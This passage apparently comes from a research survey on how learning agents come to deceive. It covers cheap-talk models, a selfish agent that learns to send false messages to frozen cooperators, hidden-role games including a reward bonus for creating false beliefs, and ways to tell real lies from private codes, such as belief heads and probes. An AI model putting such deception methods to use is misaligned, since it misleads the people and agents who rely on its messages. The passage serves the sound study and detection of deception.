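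Stronger conflict does not make successful lies more likely in equilibrium. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, both get the same payoffs as they would if messages carried no information. Honest communication is possible in some conflicts that look total. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller knows what each of two goods is worth to a buyer, who will buy at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from general praise. But the seller has no reason to misreport which good is better, so the buyer can believe that comparison. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both better off.

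A second informed sender can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose there is an action that is at least as bad for both senders as any other, and that the receiver could reasonably take under some beliefs. If the receiver takes that action whenever the two reports differ, neither sender can gain by lying while the other tells the truth. Whether a game rewards deception therefore depends on how many sources the receiver has, as well as on how far its interests differ from the sender's.

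All this assumes players that reason perfectly. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether agents that learn by trial and error reach the same outcomes. The game had six equally spaced states from 0 to 1, six messages with no initial meaning, and eleven possible actions. Each agent kept a table of how well each choice had worked in each situation. It usually took the best choice so far and experimented less as training went on. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

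Most runs ended in an equilibrium, and the others came close. Condorelli and Furlan measured communication with mutual information, scaled to give the share of uncertainty about the state that the message removes. It is 1 if the message always identifies the state and 0 if the message and the state are unrelated.

At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents communicated as much as in the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. At a bias of 0.25, even the most informative equilibrium separates only the lowest state from the other five, which removes about a quarter of the uncertainty. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

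When the bias was below 0.1, the agents communicated less than they could have. Complete honesty is an equilibrium at these biases because the states are 0.2 apart, so exaggerating by one state would move the receiver's action further from the sender's ideal than telling the truth would. Yet the agents were completely honest only when the bias was close to zero. When Condorelli and Furlan let them experiment for longer, they came closer to the best equilibrium.

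In these simulations, conflicting interests generally made the sender vaguer without letting it mislead the receiver. The exception came when low states were more common than high ones. The receiver then earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender earned more than it would have by babbling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver may have had several equally good actions to choose from. The result fails the test above, so it may be a case of learned manipulation that nobody designed. It could also be a side effect of the coarse set of actions, and repeating the simulation with a finer set would help tell the two apart.

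### One selfish agent among trained cooperators

Lies are more likely to succeed against listeners that have stopped learning. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team of agents to maximise the team's total reward while sharing what they saw with nearby teammates. They then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximise only its own reward while the others' networks stayed frozen. Finally, they let the cooperators resume training.

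The experiments used three grid tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explore a map full of obstacles, and an agent earns 1 point for entering a cell that no agent has visited. The split coverage task is similar, but only cells in the right half of the map earn points. In the path-planning task, 16 agents have to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell, and each earns 1 point for every step it spends at its goal. The table gives the average reward per agent.

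| Task | Agents | Original team | Selfish agent cannot send messages | Selfish agent can send messages | After the cooperators adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cooperators | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Cooperators | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Cooperators | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
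| Path planning | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

The ability to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in two of the tasks and more than tripled it in the third. The cooperators would have done much better if they had ignored its messages. In path planning, they earned 8.9 points each when the selfish agent could send messages and 28.0 when it could not.

The messages were lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct what a cooperator had observed from the message it sent. From the selfish agent's messages, this interpreter produced false goals and false maps of the ground the agent had covered. The cooperators' messages were truthful. An interpreter trained on one group's messages could misread an agent that had developed its own code, but the frozen listeners were still using the team's code, so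 the interpreter's output is a fair guide to how they would have understood the messages.

Researchers must also show that the listeners used the messages. In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) distinguish positive signalling, in which messages carry information about what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the receiver's state or behaviour. They warn that a drop in performance after removing a channel does not prove that agents were communicating, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped them to learn. Blumenkamp and Prorok have better evidence, from another interpreter that they trained on the information each agent had assembled from its neighbours. It showed that the cooperators' picture of which cells the team had covered became wrong when the selfish agent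 could send messages.

Nothing in the reward referred to false messages, and Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that the selfish agent was only indifferent to the others' rewards. But their training method gave it a great deal of help. It adjusted the selfish agent's weights, θₙ, in the direction

E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) × Aₙ ],

where πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes the action it took, given what all the agents observed, and Aₙ is how much better things went for the selfish agent than expected. The gradient, ∇, is taken with respect to θₙ. The sum covers every agent, because each one's action depends partly on the selfish agent's messages. Training therefore traced the effect of each message through the listeners' frozen networks and changed the message to make profitable reactions more likely. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that this kind of channel effectively gives each agent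 access to the others' internal states. A sender that had to learn from its own successes and failures might never have found such effective lies.

Blumenkamp and Prorok also ran a control in which the selfish agent was in one half of a divided map and the cooperators were in the other. The agents could still exchange messages across the divide, but the selfish agent and the cooperators no longer competed for cells. Letting the selfish agent send messages then made no difference to any agent's reward. This is good evidence that it had learned to mislead the others because doing so raised its reward when they were competing.

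Once the cooperators could adapt, they recovered to between 91% and 96% of the original team's reward, and the selfish agent did worse than when it could not send messages. This roughly matches the theory of cheap talk, since listeners that can learn need not keep acting on messages that harm them. However, only one side was learning in each stage. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both together to future work, so their results do not show whether the lies would have disappeared for good or whether the selfish agent would have found new ones.

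### Buyers that hide their preferences

Listeners can also become suspicious by working out what a sender has to gain. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shopping game that shows this, and *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the full analysis. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, earning the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. A seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets a price for each. The buyer then buys one, earning its value minus the price, and the seller earns the price. The two fruits' values add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

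Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and is 9 steps away, while the apple is worth 0.5 and is 1 step away. A naive buyer fetches the orange and earns 0.5. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer and prices it just below 9, so the buyer earns only slightly more than 0.5 from the purchase. If the buyer had fetched the apple, it would have lost 0.5, but the seller would not have discovered how much it likes oranges. If the seller had then priced the orange at, say, 5, the buyer would have earned 4.5 from buying it, for a total of 4 instead of about 1.

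Alon and colleagues built a series of increasingly sophisticated buyers and sellers. The naive buyer ignores the seller. The trusting seller assumes that the buyer is naive. The strategic buyer works out how the trusting seller will interpret its first choice, and the sceptical seller assumes that the buyer is strategic. The most sophisticated buyer takes the sceptical seller into account when it plans.

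The strategic buyer takes whichever fruit is very close, even if it much prefers the other. This reduces the mutual information between its preferences and its first choice, so the seller learns less from watching. The sceptical seller responds by ignoring the choice of a very close fruit and charging the same price for both. It still treats a long walk to a fruit as strong evidence that the buyer likes it. Alon and colleagues measure the seller's scepticism by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs before and after it sees the choice, which is zero when the beliefs don't change. The buyer at the top of the ladder can do little to deceive this seller and behaves much like the strategic buyer.

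Low mutual information does not by itself establish deception, because a buyer that always took the nearer fruit to save effort would reveal just as little. Alon and colleagues therefore also compared how each seller expected the buyer to behave with how the next buyer up the ladder actually behaved. The gap was large for the trusting seller, which held false beliefs, and much smaller for the sceptical one, which was mostly aware of its own uncertainty.

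The word "emergent" needs some care here because, although no reward term favoured hiding anything, the buyers did not discover the tactic by trial and error. They computed their best choice using a model of the seller's reasoning that the designers had built in. Alon and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Strouse and co-authors, who rewarded competing agents for reducing the mutual information between their goals and their actions. In the shopping game, mutual information fell without any reward for reducing it.

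A later study of similar simulated agents, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, found that overly cautious agents came to believe a sincere partner was trying to trick them, and lost reward as a result. So if a receiver ignores its partner, an experimenter cannot conclude that the partner has been lying. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) explores a more selective defence, in which agents look for anomalies in a partner's behaviour.

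### Roles that players must hide

In a hidden-role game such as Among Us, some players secretly work against the others and benefit from hiding it. Their role gives them a motive to deceive, but agents that learn only from reward still have to discover how, and may find that they can win without deception.

In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained four crewmates and one impostor to play a game on a simulated spaceship. The crewmates win by collecting enough fuel or by voting the impostor into jail. The impostor can freeze crewmates at close range and wins once only one is still active. Each player gains 4 points if its side wins and loses 4 if it loses. Players also get smaller rewards for handling fuel or freezing a crewmate, and crewmates are penalised when the impostor freezes them. The players cannot talk, but during a vote they can see one another's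 choices and change their own over 25 steps.

Kopparapu and colleagues trained the group ten times from different random starting points. In five runs, the impostor came to dominate by freezing crewmates. The crewmates won mainly by voting in three runs and mainly by collecting fuel in the other two. These patterns were stable, but they need not be equilibria in the sense used above. Kopparapu and colleagues think the losing side won too rarely to learn an effective response.

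The crewmates' networks had an additional output, trained to predict who the impostor was from the network's internal state. In the runs that the crewmates eventually won, this prediction became more accurate early in training. By the end, it was about equally accurate in all three types of run, presumably because the impostors had also improved. In ten further runs with simpler agents, which lacked this output and received less information during training, the impostor dominated every time.

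None of this measures deception directly, because an impostor can win by catching crewmates alone and freezing them, without giving anyone a false belief. The votes are more informative. Only votes cast at the last step count, so earlier ones are a form of cheap talk. In one episode that Kopparapu and colleagues describe, the impostor voted against one innocent crewmate and then switched to another, who was already voting for a player no longer in the game. An impostor knows that every other player is innocent, so its vote is a false accusation if the others treat votes as accusations. Showing that impostors had learned to make false accusations would require collecting early votes from many episodes and testing whether they changed how the crewmates voted.

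### Paying agents to mislead

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, compared agents that had only a role to conceal with agents that also earned a bonus for misleading others. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers know where a general is, and it takes at least two of them to drag him to safety. One red soldier tries to find and kill him, while one green player harvests trees and has no stake in his fate. Red gains 10 points if the general dies, loses 10 if blue rescues him, and gains 5 if time runs out. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The players cannot send messages, so they can mislead one another only by how they move and shoot.

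The bonus depends on how an action would change an observer's belief about the player's role. Aitchison and colleagues call the method Bayesian belief manipulation. If the player takes action a, an observer who reasons by Bayes' rule multiplies the probability it gives to the player's true role by

ρ = π\*(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z).

Here π\*(a | h) is the probability that someone with the player's true role would take that action in situation h. The denominator is the probability the observer would assign to the action without knowing the role. It is an average over every possible role z, weighted by P(z), the observer's prior probability for that role. The player's bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes its true role seem less likely.

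For example, a blue soldier knows that the other five players are one red, one green and three blue, so it initially gives each a 20% chance of being red. Suppose it thinks that a red player would walk towards the trees with probability 0.1, a green one with probability 0.6 and a blue one with probability 0.2. If the red player walks towards the trees, ρ is 0.1/0.26, or 0.38. The blue soldier's suspicion of it falls from 20% to 8%, and the red player earns a bonus of 0.96. If the red player instead fires a shot that a red player would fire with probability 0.5 and anyone else with probability 0.05, ρ is 3.6. Suspicion rises to 71%, and the red player loses 1.27.

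Red doesn't know what the observer believes, and the observer may not have seen everything that red has. Aitchison and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict what the other agents predicted about the player, and calculated the bonus from its output. Red has no reason to disguise an action when it expects that nobody will find it suspicious. The bonus is therefore subtler than a reward for behaving like another team, but it still rewards red for creating false beliefs.

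The formula has a consequence that Aitchison and colleagues do not discuss. If observers have accurate expectations of how each role behaves, the average of log ρ over the actions of a player's true role cannot be negative. The average bonus is then at most zero, which the player can reach by revealing nothing about its role. A player can earn a positive average bonus only if observers misjudge how its role behaves, or if its own estimate of their beliefs is wrong. As with cheap talk, observers who have learned how a deceiver behaves may remain uninformed, but the deceiver cannot keep misleading them on average.

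Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups with the bonus and four without it. Only red received the bonus, which made up roughly a quarter of its reward. At the end of training, blue gave the players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 against red players trained with the bonus and 0.707 against those trained without it. Aitchison and colleagues calculated that guessing from the team sizes alone would score 0.659, and concluded that the red players trained with the bonus had left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% intervals, 0.617 ± 0.08 and 0.707 ± 0.07, both include 0.659. The results suggest that the deception worked, but four groups of each kind are too few to be sure that blue would have done better to ignore what it saw.

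The bonus helped red only slightly. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 means that blue always rescues the general. The improvement appeared only at the end of training, and blue still learned to win, though more slowly.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though it had a role to hide and opponents who could shoot it. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been less valuable to red than they expected, or too difficult to learn. The second explanation resembles what happened to the losing sides in Hidden Agenda, since a red player that nearly always loses has few successes to learn from. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that agents will learn to deceive just because a game's rules seem to reward it.

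Unexpectedly, the green player began honestly but learned to disguise its role, although it had no bonus and no stake in the contest over the general. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to green players, so green had to look like something else to survive. Green's disguise is closer to emergent dishonesty than anything red did, because green's role did not call for concealment. The explanation remains untested, but if it is correct, green should stop disguising itself when blue soldiers can no longer shoot it.

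### Language models and the limits of hidden-role games

The agents in these two studies started with no knowledge of language or people. Newer agents are often language models, like the Among Us impostors described earlier, and can argue, accuse and make excuses in ordinary words. Researchers have also used Among Us to test probes for deception, and the bluffing card game Coup to test ways to make agents lie less.

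A language model can also be trained on such games with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which rewards it for winning against other models that are training too. If a model trained this way deceives well as an impostor, the cause could be the reward, the human deceit in its training text, or the role in its prompt.

Comparisons can separate some of these explanations. If the model deceived just as often before it had played any games for reward, it did not learn to deceive from them. If it deceives more afterwards, an experimenter can train a second copy on the same number of games with a reward that does not depend on whether the others identify the impostor. Any difference between the copies is better evidence that the reward for concealment caused the increase. The test for cheap talk also applies here. If the other players vote more accurately when they cannot read the impostor's messages,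 those messages are misleading them, even if every sentence is literally true.

An impostor that passes all these tests has shown that it can deceive when its role calls for it. This matters because an agent that cannot conceal a role in a simple game is unlikely to manage it in a harder setting. But the role, the rules and the reward all favoured concealment, so success in the game is not evidence that the agent would deceive without them. Testing this would require placing the trained agent in a task where it has no role to hide and honesty earns at least as much reward as lying. If it misled its partners there more often than an otherwise identical agent that had never played an impostor, its learned deception would have carried over beyond the original game.

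## Checking whether a false message is only a convention

An observer has to know what an agent's message means before calling it false. That is usually easy when agents use English, but many learned codes start as arbitrary symbols. "1" may come to mean "the answer is 1", "the answer is 0" or nothing, and an observer who assumes the ordinary meaning can count messages as lies when they aren't.

### Two codes that work equally well

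The standard example is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In its smallest version, a sender sees which of two states, 0 or 1, has occurred and sends one of two signals, also labelled 0 and 1. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state. Both earn 1 point if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The signals mean nothing at first and gain meaning only through repeated trials (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024, *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*).

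If neither agent randomises, each has four possible rules: keep the label, reverse it, always choose 0 or always choose 1. Of the 16 possible pairs of rules, two succeed in every round. In one, both agents keep the label. In the other, both reverse it, so the receiver recovers the true state. An observer who reads "1" as "state 1" would conclude that the sender in the second pair always lies, although the receiver always guesses correctly. If that sender then sent "1" in state 1, the observer would count the message as honest, but it would make the receiver guess wrong.

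Researchers can work out the code by recording which state goes with each signal. But a record of only one sender's messages cannot show that this sender lies, because a sender that always lies looks exactly like one that uses the reversed code. The meaning has to come from somewhere else, such as other agents' use of the signal or the reward attached to it. In the consensus game, the reward sets the meaning because answering 1 earns the accuracy reward only if the truth is 1. This reward fixes the meaning less firmly when accuracy has less weight.

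### A population that always says 0

When Seier and colleagues trained a fairly conforming population on the Congress network without other-play, all the agents learned to answer 0 whatever their private signals indicated. They were right in half of the episodes, because the truth is 0 half the time.

The habit pays because it produces agreement from the first step, without the early random guesses that cost agents reward.

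Every agent in this population says 0 whatever it believes, so its answer reveals nothing and cannot mislead the other agents. A belief head would still make many of these agents look like liars. With nothing to learn from its neighbours' answers, an agent can base its belief only on its private signal. That signal points towards 1 half the time, so about half of the agents with signals would say 0 while believing 1. Agents without signals would have beliefs close to 0.5, so tiny errors in the belief head could determine whether they counted as liars.

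Agents can form conventions without planning or agreeing to them. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 24 agents to gather coloured berries. An agent earned 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and could replant unripe berries in any colour. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour, so everyone gained from settling on one. The agents learned to do this by trial and error, even when it meant planting a colour other than their favourite. An observer who assumed that agents planting red berries preferred red would have been wrong about some of them.

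### How other-play works

Other-play prevents agents from relying on an arbitrary label. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner one has never trained with. The paper gives the example of two players who must independently choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate runs usually settle on different ones, and picking among the nine at random gives an average reward of only 0.11. Other-play shuffles the nine equivalent levers separately for each agent during training. The agents can then coordinate reliably only on the 0.9 lever, so agents in every run learn to choose it.

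To use the method, a researcher first has to find a symmetry, which is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. In the consensus game, this means swapping 0 and 1 everywhere. The truth and the answers change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, a private signal x becomes 1 − x, and silence stays the same. Training then goes as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly decides, separately for each agent, whether to swap that agent's labels.
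2. At each step, an agent with swapped labels sees the swapped versions of its private signal and of all the previous answers it observes.
3. The network chooses an answer from what it sees.
4. The simulator reverses the swap on that answer before passing it to the neighbours and calculating the rewards.

Suppose an agent with swapped labels has a private signal of 1.6 and a neighbour that answered 1. Its network receives the signal as −0.6 and the neighbour's answer as 0. If the network answers 0, the neighbours receive a 1.

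This changes what the agents are trained to maximise. Ordinarily, agent i learns to increase its expected reward, Jⁱ(π¹, …, πⁿ), given the policies of all n agents. Under other-play, it learns to increase

E[Jⁱ(φ¹(π¹), …, φⁿ(πⁿ))],

where each φ is either the swap or no change, with equal probability, and E is the average over these random assignments. Hu and colleagues wrote the objective for agents that share one reward, and Seier and colleagues extended it to agents with separate rewards.

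Under other-play, a network that always outputs 0 does badly, because the simulator turns about half of the agents' zeros into ones and neighbours then agree only half the time. A rule such as "repeat the answer most neighbours just gave" still works, because the swap applies both to what the agent sees and to what it outputs. Any agreement therefore has to come from something that happened during the episode, such as a private signal or an early guess, but other-play does not make conforming answers informative.

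Researchers usually turn the relabelling off when they evaluate agents trained with other-play. When Seier and colleagues did this, their agents went back to all starting with 0 and staying there, and were again right half the time. The agents had learned to use the swaps as a source of randomness. Whenever the network gave an answer at the first step, that answer was 0, and the swaps turned this into a mixture of zeros and ones. Seier and colleagues therefore kept the relabelling on in both training and evaluation.

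### Conventions that survive relabelling

Other-play removes a convention only if relabelling disrupts it. With conformity as the only reward, agents in the consensus game learned to use their private signals to coordinate their answers. Each signal favours the truth about 62% of the time, so two agents that follow their signals agree about 53% of the time. Two agents that both answer against their signals agree equally often. Swapping the labels also swaps the signals, so it disrupts neither habit. If agents answered before hearing from anyone else, a belief head would classify almost no agents as liars under the first habit and almost all of them as liars under the second, although the rewards are identical. Seier and colleagues dealt with this by removing the private signals when α = 0.

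A reversed code could also survive at other settings if agents gave the opposite of what they believed and their neighbours learned to reverse those answers. The accuracy reward discourages this, but only weakly when α is low. An agent that is 62% sure would lose about 0.072 in reward per step by reversing its answer at α = 1, and only 0.014 at α = 0.2, provided that it agreed with its neighbours equally often either way.

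On the Bluesky and Congress networks, most first answers from agents with private signals matched the truth across the reward weightings, which is evidence against a reversed code. On the Hadza network, more first answers were wrong, which Seier and colleagues attribute to chance. A reversed code would produce the same pattern, so the Hadza agents' first answers are worth checking over many episodes.

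Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a simple example of two incompatible conventions that other-play can learn. Two players choose between two levers, see each other's choice, and choose again. They score 1 point in each round if they match and −1 if they don't. Because the levers' labels are shuffled, the players can match only by luck in the first round. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Two players who share either convention average 0.5 points a game, but a player who repeats and a partner who switches average −0.5. Other-play learned both conventions about equally often.

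Treutlein and colleagues proved that agents can solve this problem by using the same tie-breaking rule to choose among equally good policies. But the rule can itself be arbitrary, so the agents' designers would need to agree on it in advance.

Agents can also learn whom to follow. In the consensus game, relabelling leaves their identity numbers unchanged, so they can all learn to copy one central agent. If an agent says 0 while believing 1 because of this convention, the message is still a lie, since 0 keeps its usual meaning. Under a reversed code, 0 means 1, so an answer that looks like a lie may be an accurate report.

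Researchers must also know the symmetries before they can use other-play. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) describes how agents can learn the symmetries instead, and applies the method to messages with no prior meaning. Agents that have not trained together can coordinate on such messages because the messages have different costs and some intentions are more common than others. These differences presumably give agents a non-arbitrary way to match messages to intentions.

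Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that blocking an arbitrary choice does not provide a better way to choose. If two players must pick the same one of five equivalent cards, other-play stops them from always picking green but gives them nothing else to agree on. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner is directing its attention. In the consensus game, agents can use their neighbours' earlier answers to coordinate.

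### Testing for a private code

One check is to give a trained network an observation and its relabelled version, and compare the outputs. If the network outputs 1 with probability 0.8 for the original, it should output 0 with probability 0.8 for the relabelled version. If it favours 0 for both, it is biased towards that label. Passing this test rules out such a bias, but not a reversed code, in which 0 means 1 and 1 means 0.

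A second check, called cross-play, pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their own partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and combining it with an extra training task raised it to 22.07. Some agents still had a private code that shuffling does not disrupt, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

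If apparently false messages work well only between agents that trained together, they probably belong to a private code. If they work equally well with agents from another training run, they don't depend on a code specific to one run, though separate runs may have learned the same convention. In the consensus game, researchers could move an agent that appears to lie into a population from another run. If it still switches its answer to match its new neighbours while its belief head indicates a different answer, a code shared with its old neighbours is an unlikely explanation.

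Researchers also need to know whether the messages carry information and whether anyone responds to them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) show that agents can send informative messages that no one responds to. Two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted. The payoffs changed every round, so each agent had a reason to find out what the other would do. The messages predicted the sender's next action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

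The correlation between agents' messages and their own actions was still 0.20 when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the agents could not have been learning to inform each other. It arose because the same network layers produced both actions and messages, and it fell to 0.03 when separate networks produced them. If an agent seems to announce one action and then takes another, its message could have the same accidental origin. The consensus game is less likely to have this problem because the answers themselves earn rewards.

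Lowe and colleagues tested whether listeners respond to messages by changing one agent's message, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the effect on the other agent's action probabilities. The message had almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. Averaging over different situations without changing the message can miss real responses. If a message that truthfully announces an action makes the listener go left in some games and right in others, the message and the listener's choice may look unrelated overall.

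Silencing the channel is a cruder test, because a network that has never received blank messages may fail when it gets them, even if the original messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel and comparing their rewards. Replacing a message with another that the listener often receives also avoids much of the problem.

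Together, the two measurements help to show what a false-looking message is doing:

| | Listeners respond | Listeners do not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Message carries information about the state** | The agents are communicating, and a false message can mislead | The information may be a by-product of training, and the message misleads no listener in the game |
| **Message carries no information about the state** | The message may help agents to coordinate, like a leader's random guess | The message is babble |

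A response does not show that the listener's belief has changed, since a conforming agent may copy an answer it thinks is wrong.

### Partners that succeed while misreading each other

Even perfect coordination does not prove that agents share a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents play Lewis's game from separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Both earn 1 point if the action suits the light and lose 1 if it doesn't. Neither knows in advance which action suits which light, and neither sees what the other sees or does. The agents take turns as sender and receiver.

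Across 1,000 repetitions, pairs of agents learned to earn the full reward. Kondylidis and colleagues then found that if the sender had received its own signal, it would have taken the same action as the receiver only 49% of the time. In about 40% of the repetitions, the sender and receiver almost always read the signals the same way, and in another 40% they almost never did.

The following example shows how opposite readings can work when red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it.

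| Agent | Signal for red | Signal for green | Response to X | Response to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Close | Open |
| B | Y | X | Open | Close |

When agent A sees red, it sends X, while agent B sends Y, and each correctly opens the switch on receiving the other's signal. But if A received X, its own signal for red, it would close the switch. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes such role-dependent codes as separate codes rather than a common language.

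An observer who used A's dictionary to read B's messages would think that B always lied. If A assumed that B read X the same way A did, it would infer from their success that closing the switch was right for red. A would then hold a false belief about the game even though B had done nothing to deceive it.

The misunderstanding starts to reduce reward when a new partner joins. After a third agent joined the pairs, the average reward settled at 0.80, equivalent to success in 90% of rounds. Groups that started with three agents, all playing with one another, averaged 0.99 and read the signals the same way 98% of the time. They also did well when a fourth agent joined. When two of the three could not play with each other, agreement on the signals fell back to 50%.

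Three agents are enough to produce a common code because each has to understand both of the others. If C responds to message X in the same way whoever sends it, A and B must use X to mean the same thing, and the same holds for every other pair. This argument fails when listeners can tell who is speaking and learn separate meanings for each sender's messages. Agents in the consensus game know which neighbour gave which answer, so a large population does not guarantee a common code there.

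### Outsiders who rely on the ordinary meaning

A code that everyone in a group understands can still mislead outsiders. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents, without telling them how either had been trained. People averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with one trained using other-play, though other differences between the agents may explain part of the gap. Both agents had trained only to maximise a score they shared with their partners, so they had no incentive to mislead them. The self-play agent therefore did not deceive people, though they may have misunderstood its conventions.

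The case is different if the sender gains from the misunderstanding. Suppose delivery companies use agents to trade with one another, and the agents learn to write "guaranteed" for any delivery that is more likely than not to arrive on time. The other agents interpret the word accordingly, but a customer who reads the same message takes it literally and pays extra. The message is accurate under the agents' code but false in the ordinary sense of the word, and the company's agent earns more because the customer believes it.

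Researchers could test whether this is learned deception by retraining the agents without the customers' payments, just as they could remove the benefit of the bluff in the war game. If the agents then used "guaranteed" less often, the payments had been encouraging them to mislead. A habit that began as a harmless convention could therefore become deceptive if the agents kept learning after they started selling to customers.

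## Establishing what the agent believed when it spoke

Once an observer knows what a message means, calling it a lie still requires evidence that the sender believed something else. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a language model believes a statement:

1. The text in front of the model clearly supports the statement, for example because a tool has just returned it.
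2. The model makes the statement when researchers remove the pressure to deny it and change as little else as possible.
3. The model did well on training material that it could not have mastered without learning the statement.

A falsehood is called contextual if a careful reader can find evidence of it in the transcript. Otherwise it is called introspective, because the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

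Lies in the consensus game are introspective, in that the agent misreports its own belief. A private signal and some neighbours' answers are rarely enough to determine the truth, so the game's transcript does not reveal what an agent concluded from them. Researchers have four main ways to look for that belief.

| Instrument | What it compares with the message | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
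| Belief head | A prediction of the truth from the agent's internal state | Access to the network, and many episodes with a known truth | It can find information that the agent does not use |
| Written plan | The agent's private statement of what it intends | An agent that can write | The text may not reflect what caused the action |
| Probe for lying | A score computed from the network's internal activity | Labelled examples of lies and honest statements | It can respond to a role, a topic or a choice of words |
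| Private question | The agent's answer about what it believes | An agent that can answer | The answer may be dishonest, or the question may change later play |

### The belief head

Seier and colleagues froze the network's other weights while training the belief head, so this training could not change what the agents did or remembered. They adjusted the head to minimise the squared difference between its output and the hidden truth. Suppose the truth is 1 in 70% of the situations that leave an agent in a particular internal state. If the head outputs 1 in that state, its average squared error is 0.30. If it outputs 0.7, the error is 0.21, the lowest possible. A well-trained head therefore outputs the probability that the truth is 1, given the agent's internal state.

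Only agents that answer can count as lying, so the measure misses withholding.

The head may be unreliable at low α, where the population is often wrong and the training error is noisy, so Seier and colleagues checked it with a private-signal disagreement score. For an agent with private signal x, the score is x − 0.5 if most of the agents that answered at the last step chose 0, and 0.5 − x if most chose 1. An agent with a signal of 2.1 in a population that settles on 0 scores 1.6. When α was between 0 and 0.5, the liars' average scores were mostly positive, as expected if these agents were following a majority that their own evidence contradicted. When α was above 0.5, the head's output seldom differed from the agents' answers. This also supports the head, because agents at these values earn most of their reward by being right.

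A positive average is weaker evidence if the liars come mostly from episodes in which the majority was wrong. Private signals centre on the truth, so in those episodes the average agent with a signal scores 0.5, whether or not it lies. Comparing liars with honest agents from the same episodes would remove this problem. The check also covers only agents with private signals, which excludes most of the agents on Bluesky and in Congress, the two networks with the most lying.

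A more basic objection is that information in an agent's internal state need not be a belief that guides its behaviour. The network receives the private signal again at every step, so the head could learn to read it even if the policy had learned to ignore it and copy the neighbours. The check cannot rule this out, because such an agent could still get a high disagreement score whenever its signal opposed the majority. The parameter count that Seier and colleagues give also suggests that the head has a hidden layer of its own, so it might combine evidence that the policy never combined.

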